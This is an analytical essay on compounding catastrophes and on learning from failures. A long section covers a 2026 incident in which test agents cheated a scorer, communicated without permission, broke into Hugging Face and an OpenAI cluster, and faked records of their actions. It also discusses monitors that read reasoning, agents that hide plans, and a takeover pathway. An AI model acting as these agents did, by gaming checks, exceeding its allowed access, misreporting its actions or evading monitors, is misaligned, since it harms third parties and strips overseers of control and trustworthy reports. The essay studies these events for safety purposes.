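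The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, argues that AI is turning separate risks into risks to the whole system. It uses the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every layer of protection has holes and a disaster happens when the holes line up. A pandemic and a blackout together could make holes in several layers at once. But the report mostly describes its worst cases one field at a time and doesn't estimate how often a combination of disasters would prevent recovery.

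A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates why it matters that dependencies run both ways. Suppose an attack disables 20% of a country's power. Every 1% of power lost stops a further *c*% of essential workers from doing their jobs, and every 1% of workers lost takes out a further *c*% of the power. Once these effects have worked through, the total share of power lost is

20% ÷ (1 − *c*²)

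If a pandemic has also taken 20% of the workers, the total becomes

20% ÷ (1 − *c*)

| *c* | Power lost after the attack alone | Power lost after the attack and the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 100% |

The pandemic makes little difference when the two systems depend only weakly on each other, but when the dependence is strong, it causes a country that would have kept 44% of its power after the attack to lose all of it. Generators, spare staff and manual controls all reduce *c*. The calculation leaves out repairs, so it exaggerates how easily a country would fail completely.

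### A pandemic during a long blackout

A blackout would make a deadly disease harder to avoid. Isolation is the best protection against a disease that kills most of those it infects, but people can't stay at home for long without running water or a way to keep food from spoiling. They would have to queue for supplies or crowd into the few heated buildings. The disease would also slow repairs to the power grid.

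Suppose, again with invented numbers, that crews need 30 days to restore power and the country has enough food for 45, so it can survive the blackout. If illness and fear keep half the crews at home, repairs take 60 days and food runs out 15 days before the power returns. Food runs out too soon if more than a third of the crews are absent.

Some nuclear power stations would add another danger, because they need electricity to cool their fuel even after they shut down. In 2011, a tsunami cut the power at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Rodriguez expects fallout from meltdowns after a collapse to raise the death toll, but not to spread widely enough to kill everyone.

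Her estimate for 800,000 survivors already assumes a combined disaster, something like a severe nuclear winter together with biological weapons. She is still fairly optimistic, partly because survivors would have to manage without normal farming for a decade at most.

A pandemic and a blackout would together rule out recovery only if repairs took longer than supplies lasted in almost every part of the world. The disease would also have to remain dangerous long enough to stop any region that still functioned from helping the others.

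### A blackout imposed to contain rogue agents

Governments might cause a blackout themselves to stop rogue agents. Gruetzemacher lists the systems that governments could shut down in rough order of the harm each shutdown would do, from data centres (the least) to electricity (the most).

Gruetzemacher thinks that even a network shutdown, if it took out digital systems for days, could cause tremendous shocks to supply chains or break them completely. Cutting the electricity would be worse. He thinks a widespread shutdown would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. In a cold country, losing the natural gas supply in midwinter could be especially dangerous.

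The harm would grow for as long as the agents remained a threat. Suppose a shutdown kills 100,000 people in its first week, and the weekly number doubles as supplies run down. The total would reach 1.5 million after four weeks and 25.5 million after eight. Finding and removing the agents in four weeks instead of eight would therefore save 24 million lives.

Leaders would be under great pressure to end the shutdown early, particularly if the agents seemed to have stopped operating. If the agents were still active, leaders might have to order a second shutdown with fewer reserves. A country that started with 60 days of food and used 40 days' worth in the first shutdown would have only 20 days' worth left for the second.

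Gruetzemacher suggests reducing this pressure by disconnecting the networks before turning the power back on. People would get their lights, refrigerators and water pumps back while the agents remained cut off from one another. Grid operators would still need a way to coordinate the restart. In RAND's robot insurgency exercise, many participants thought existing systems could be fatally compromised and wanted secure communications and backup systems in place beforehand.

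Gruetzemacher also considers a shutdown that starts by default if nobody can reach the people in charge. This would help if rogue agents had cut them off, but a storm or an epidemic might also make them unreachable, and the shutdown could then turn a local emergency into a national one. He acknowledges that automatic triggers generally don't suit the most drastic measures, because a false alarm would do so much harm.

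A deliberate shutdown has a large advantage over an attack because the people who ordered it can end it and can try to leave the equipment undamaged. It would become unrecoverable only if the restart failed almost everywhere, or if the agents survived and people became too weak to fight them. Careful preparation makes both less likely, but a shutdown improvised in a panic could do serious damage without removing the agents.

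### Agents that benefit from someone else's disaster

Rogue agents could also benefit from a crisis they did not help cause. During a pandemic, a company might have fewer people watching its AI systems and give those systems more to do. Governments might grant AI systems emergency access to hospitals or supply networks. Several unrelated agents might notice the same opportunity without communicating.

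A modest loss of staff could allow rogue agents to spread. In the earlier example, agents that would otherwise grow in number by half each week declined if defenders removed 40% of them weekly, but increased if defenders removed 30%. If the share removed were proportional to the number of defenders at work, a pandemic that kept a quarter of them at home would cut it from 40% to 30%, and the agents would increase.

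The agents could also make the original disaster worse. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a rogue AI would not need to build an army of robots, because it could hack existing systems, spread false information and obtain money and computing power. It also warns that disinformation timed to coincide with an attack could affect how people interpret the attack and limit their options. In two of the four runs of RAND's robot insurgency exercise, participants discussed how the public would react, worrying first about panic and later about what people might do to defend themselves against the AI.

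Rogue agents would gain most from a crisis that kept people busy but left the computers running, such as a moderately severe pandemic or a war elsewhere. A long blackout would hinder the defenders, but it would also shut down the data centres the agents needed.

The agents would end people's chance of recovery only if they gained something during the crisis that they could keep afterwards, such as control of weapons or of systems people need to survive. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before it could threaten humanity, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. AI would need to improve less if a disaster had already weakened the people opposing it.

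### RAND's remark on combined attacks

In its 2025 study of extinction, RAND mostly considered one method at a time but recognised that a capable adversary might use several. According to extracts in The Sociable, the researchers wrote that an engineered pathogen might not have to stay more than 99% lethal if someone also launched nuclear weapons at any surviving population centres.

A pathogen that killed 99% of people would leave 80 million alive. If nuclear strikes then killed 90% of the survivors, 8 million would remain, the same number as after a pathogen that killed 99.9%.

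Killing that many of the survivors would be difficult. Vermeer notes in Scientific American that people are too dispersed for the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads to hit everyone. The survivors of a pandemic would be even harder to target, because many would have survived by staying in remote places. Strikes could more easily destroy the few cities that still had working factories and laboratories, which might prevent recovery even if millions of people were still alive.

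The remark does not apply directly to cyberattacks. Unlike a nuclear strike, which kills people at once, a cyberattack on a power grid would kill most of its victims through cold, thirst and hunger, so others would have time to help. The remark is also about an attacker who wants to kill everyone, so it has little bearing on a pandemic and a blackout that happen to coincide.

### Past societies that faced several shocks

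Around 1200 BC, several civilisations in the eastern Mediterranean collapsed within a few decades. The Hittite Empire disappeared, and the Greeks stopped writing for roughly 400 years. In *1177 B.C.*, the archaeologist Eric Cline blames a combination of drought, famine, earthquakes, invasions and the loss of trade, and argues that these societies could probably have survived any one of those shocks.

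Other societies nearby did much better. Egypt survived, though weakened, and the Phoenician cities on the coast of what is now Lebanon later prospered. The Greeks eventually learned to write again by adapting the Phoenician alphabet, so a society that had come through the crisis helped another recover what it had lost.

Later examples are more encouraging. In the fourteenth century, England and France went through a severe famine, the Black Death and a long war with each other, but both kingdoms survived. In China, cold weather, drought, epidemics and rebellion helped bring down the Ming dynasty in 1644. The Qing dynasty that replaced it kept much of the old system of government, and China's population later grew far larger than before.

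In 2024, Philip Riris and colleagues studied archaeological evidence from 16 regions, spanning 30,000 years. They found that populations that had gone through more frequent downturns were better at resisting and recovering from later ones. This suggests that people learn from repeated shocks, but it is weaker evidence about shocks that arrive together.

None of these societies depended on electricity or on parts from the other side of the world. Most of their people grew food near their homes and could carry on after the government fell. The societies were also separate enough that a collapse in the Mediterranean had no effect on the Americas. A modern combination of disasters could reach every continent, but people would have far better knowledge and tools for dealing with it.

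### Why combinations might still be survivable

Combined disasters should be much rarer than single ones. If a terrible pandemic and a long blackout each had a 1% chance of starting in any year, and neither affected the other, both would start in the same year about once in 10,000 years. Causing two disasters deliberately would also be harder than causing one. An attacker with a one-in-ten chance of succeeding at each of two independent attacks would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of succeeding at both.

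Real disasters are not independent, though. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* says that the risk of someone releasing a dangerous pathogen may be especially high during conflicts between great powers. States are also most likely to attack one another's power grids during such conflicts. In exercises run by Shenk and colleagues, participants dealt with a pandemic while states and other groups raced to obtain similar pathogens. The participants wanted better intelligence and monitoring of who was acquiring weapons. An adversary could also wait for one disaster to happen and then cause the other.

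Another reason for hope is that disasters usually reach different places at different times. COVID-19 took months to spread around the world, so some countries could learn from others. An adversary could remove much of this advantage by attacking many power grids on the same day, and so could a pathogen that spread undetected. If an AI already had control, delays between regions would not help people much, because the AI could deal with the regions one at a time.

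Places that escape the worst can also send help. The February 2021 storm delayed about six million doses of COVID-19 vaccine across the United States, but suppliers cleared most of the backlog within about two weeks because their factories and most roads were still working. But help can also cause harm. Nine months after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, United Nations peacekeepers accidentally brought cholera to the country, and it killed nearly 10,000 people. During an engineered pandemic, places that were still healthy might refuse to send anyone. An adversary could encourage this by spreading rumours that helpers were infected, or could attack the ports and railways the helpers relied on.

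One disaster can also weaken another. A blackout that grounded flights would slow the spread of a disease and stop agents on any computers without backup power. This limits an AI more than it limits human attackers, because an AI that still needed people to run its power stations could not safely cause a pandemic or blackout that stopped those people from working. People who only wanted to destroy would not have that reason to hold back.

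## Do survivable failures teach enough to prevent the worst one?

People who survive a disaster get a chance to prevent the next one, but they can waste it. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Investigators soon suspected the flight-control software, and the American aviation regulator estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The regulator let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months after the first crash, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

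A survivable failure helps to prevent a worse one only if people find its cause, if those with the power to act on it do so in time, and if the lesson still holds for the next system. After the first 737 MAX crash, the regulator had a good idea of the cause but didn't act fast enough to prevent the second. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State knew from heavier bridges how hard the wind could push, but theirs was so light and flexible that the wind set it twisting, and it fell in 1940, four months after it opened.

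If each of these conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, people would learn what they needed from only about half of their failures (0.8³). How much that matters depends on how often a failure is the unrecoverable one. Suppose each serious failure has a chance *p* of being unrecoverable, and each one that people survive has a chance *q* of teaching them enough to prevent any more. The chance that they learn in time is

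(1 − *p*) × *q* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

| Chance that a failure is unrecoverable (*p*) | Chance of learning from a survivable one (*q*) | Chance of learning in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 10% | 66% |
| 20% | 50% | 67% |
| 20% | 10% | 29% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a long run of warnings is only reassuring if people are good at using them.

### What people fixed after COVID-19 and NotPetya

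Nobody has established how COVID-19 began. Advisers to the World Health Organization said in 2025 that the evidence favoured spread from animals, but that they could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the data they needed. Governments therefore don't know which precaution would have prevented the pandemic.

Scientists learned much more about how to respond, including how to make mRNA vaccines quickly and how far the virus travels through the air. Governments have acted on only some of this. Most countries adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but they postponed the hardest part, which covers sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines developed from them. The United States stayed out, and that August its health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Engineers published a standard for cleaner indoor air in 2023, but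 most buildings do not have to meet it.

Some of what people learned from COVID-19 may not apply to a deadlier disease. COVID-19 killed roughly 1% or fewer of the people it infected, and most essential workers kept going to work. We can't infer that they would do the same if a disease killed half the people it infected.

People knew part of the remedy for NotPetya before the attack. The malware spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March 2017. In May another worm, WannaCry, used the same flaw and disrupted British hospitals. Many companies still had not installed the fix when NotPetya arrived more than six weeks later.

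Some victims did change afterwards. Maersk had needed about two months to recover fully, and its staff told Wired in 2018 that managers now approved almost every security measure they asked for. But NotPetya had shown that attackers could reach thousands of organisations by hiding malware in one supplier's software update, and Russian spies used the same method in 2020. About 18,000 customers of the American company SolarWinds installed the infected update.

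### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented AI failure so far happened at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a practice program in a specified way and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on isolating the agents from the internet and from one another. Roughly a third of the tasks were accidentally impossible.

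Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for other agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got it, so they spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the agents had no need to fool it.

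These are the main dates, mostly from the technical report by OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
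| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over one of its internal services, and repairs it |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects agents in its own systems and connects them to Hugging Face |
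| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI locks away the main model's weights and stops all training and use of it |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. An unreleased research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, accounted for about 5% of the activity.

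### Why people could recover

Hugging Face could repair the damage by ordinary means. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It had found no sign of tampering with its public models. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a task that would normally have taken days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran an openly available model on its own computers.

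OpenAI had an even larger advantage, because the agents ran on its machines and it could switch them off. But it found another version of the research model still running on 29 July, six days after it thought it had shut them all down.

Luck helped too. Most of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at about the same time on 12 July, and nobody knows why, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. It also had a capable security team, and a hospital without one might have suffered much more harm before anyone noticed.

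Between 13 and 19 July, agents then gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and no outsider has investigated this. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that the public evidence doesn't rule out that agents set up lasting copies of themselves inside OpenAI or stole their own weights. Patel doubts they did, because the results would probably be obvious by now.

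### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had at least three good opportunities to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The team that saw the message board in late May could have raised the alarm, and the staff who followed up the June alert could have stopped the test. The third came on 5 July, when staff closed the security holes they had found and accidentally erased the message board. But the agents still looked for ways around restrictions, and they had a new board within about a day of the tests resuming.

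OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders handling the July response had not realised that agents were communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first treated even the attack on Hugging Face mainly as a security problem. Security teams naturally fix the vulnerabilities they find, but that does little about agents that keep searching for others.

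The public had also not known about earlier incidents, so other companies could not learn from them. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, using it to share answers to their tasks. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked the software service RubyGems two months before they attacked Hugging Face, though it described their actions there as benign.

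### How well anyone has found the causes

OpenAI attributes the incident to agents cheating, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. The evidence for persistence is strong. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

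OpenAI's training may have encouraged the cheating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward.

OpenAI also hadn't applied the safeguards it uses for its public products. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the same safeguards would restrain a more capable model.

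The outside investigation was much narrower. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI without payment. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the planned fixes would work, and the later break-in at the company. The public therefore has only OpenAI's answer to the question that matters most for prevention.

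The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 long records of agents' actions, although the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. People investigating AI incidents still need the company's permission, while official investigators of a plane crash can demand the evidence whether or not the airline agrees.

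### Warning shot, near-takeover or misbehaviour?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" because it showed that agents can now get around technical controls, work together and do dangerous things that nobody told them to do.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, considers it far more serious. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Some readers took this to mean that a takeover might be only months away. Cotra later explained that she thinks agents will probably be able to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. They might then disable the systems meant to catch them and bring newer models into the group. If the company handed more and more of its work to those models, the agents could gain control of it, and might seize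 power once governments and armies depended on its AI.

Her percentage is a subjective estimate, since nobody knows how many steps a takeover would require or how hard the remaining ones would be. The agents completed something like the first step when they gained control of a research cluster, but there is no public evidence that keeping control was one of their goals.

Other experts thought people were reading too much into the incident. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the system had done what OpenAI asked, by cheating. Oli Buckley of Loughborough University compared the system to a dog that goes to fetch a ball and leaves through an open garden gate, in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*. The computer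 scientist Cal Newport likewise thought the unpredictability of language models could explain the incident without a rogue intelligence.

These comments date from July, before the detailed reports, which make the dog comparison look less apt. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then joined in, while others recognised the same thing and refused. At most six considered alerting a person, and none did.

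The sceptics had a stronger case about the agents' goals. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and one that has escaped its servers and is trying to evade human control. By that standard the agents were misbehaving, because they were trying to pass a test. The article also points out that safety researchers had long expected an AI to cause harm by pursuing its assigned task too far. An agent can therefore do a great deal of damage without trying to evade human control, but it is much easier to stop if it isn't trying to.

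### What changed afterwards

OpenAI made the largest changes. It paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It began rewarding agents for stopping safely when a task was impossible, and set clearer rules about who could halt a test. Its monitoring had not covered the tests involved in the incident. By November it covered all internal use of models with access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

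Other organisations looked for similar failures and found them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies. The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of its 122 test runs. More than 100 companies signed a call for joint defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, but it included no binding commitments.

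On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI had become willing to give up a release, but weaker evidence that it had learned how to prevent the behaviour, which had turned up again in a new model two months after the attack. A stricter release standard would not have prevented the attack itself, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of it. Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover that model for a similar reason, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could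 have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

In August, 30 House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI 23 questions, and Casar called its reply insufficient, according to 80,000 Hours. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and called OpenAI's decision to keep testing in a compromised environment "reckless". Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders also announced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The Senate investigation could help find the causes, which is the first condition for learning, if it covers what the outside researchers agreed to leave out.

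Many people in the industry doubt that any of this is enough. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said no AI company had a robust solution. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to prepare ways of slowing AI development. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, accused OpenAI of treating the problem as mostly prosaic and fixable with ordinary engineering.

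### Agents that hide from people

The agents in July were trying to deceive a scoring program and put little effort into deceiving people. Many wanted to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators studied contained faked entries. But the fakes the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

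This lends some support to Sam Marks's suggestion that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it. It also bears on the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano about how much people can learn from weaker systems. People got to see how agents cheat and cooperate, but those agents were barely trying to hide.

OpenAI's most important new safeguard is the AI monitor that reads agents' written reasoning. The monitor would be much less useful against agents that kept their plans out of that reasoning, and careless training could produce such agents. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

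Even a response that prevents most failures could leave most of the worst ones. Suppose agents cheat openly in 90 test runs and secretly in 10, and better monitoring and training then prevent 90% of the open cheating but only 10% of the secret cheating. Nine runs of each kind remain, so half of the remaining cheating is secret. A company that could see only the open cheating would think it had solved 90% of the problem.

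Cotra fears that future groups of agents will hide their actions better, and she told the Dwarkesh Podcast that July's incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". If she is right, people cannot count on learning what they missed from another public failure.

Some lessons should hold even if agents lie. Physically disconnecting test computers from the internet still works. Records that agents cannot alter are still useful, and so is a rule that staff must stop a test first and argue about it later. Researchers may also be able to examine more than what a model writes. Astral Codex Ten describes a case in which Anthropic used an experimental tool to read a model's internal activity and found the model working out how to hide that it had seen the answers to a test.

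People can also practise detecting deception before they face a dangerous case, by building simulated attackers that try to hide. When Anthropic's monitor misses a simulated attack, staff can study it and try again, which they might not be able to do after a real one.
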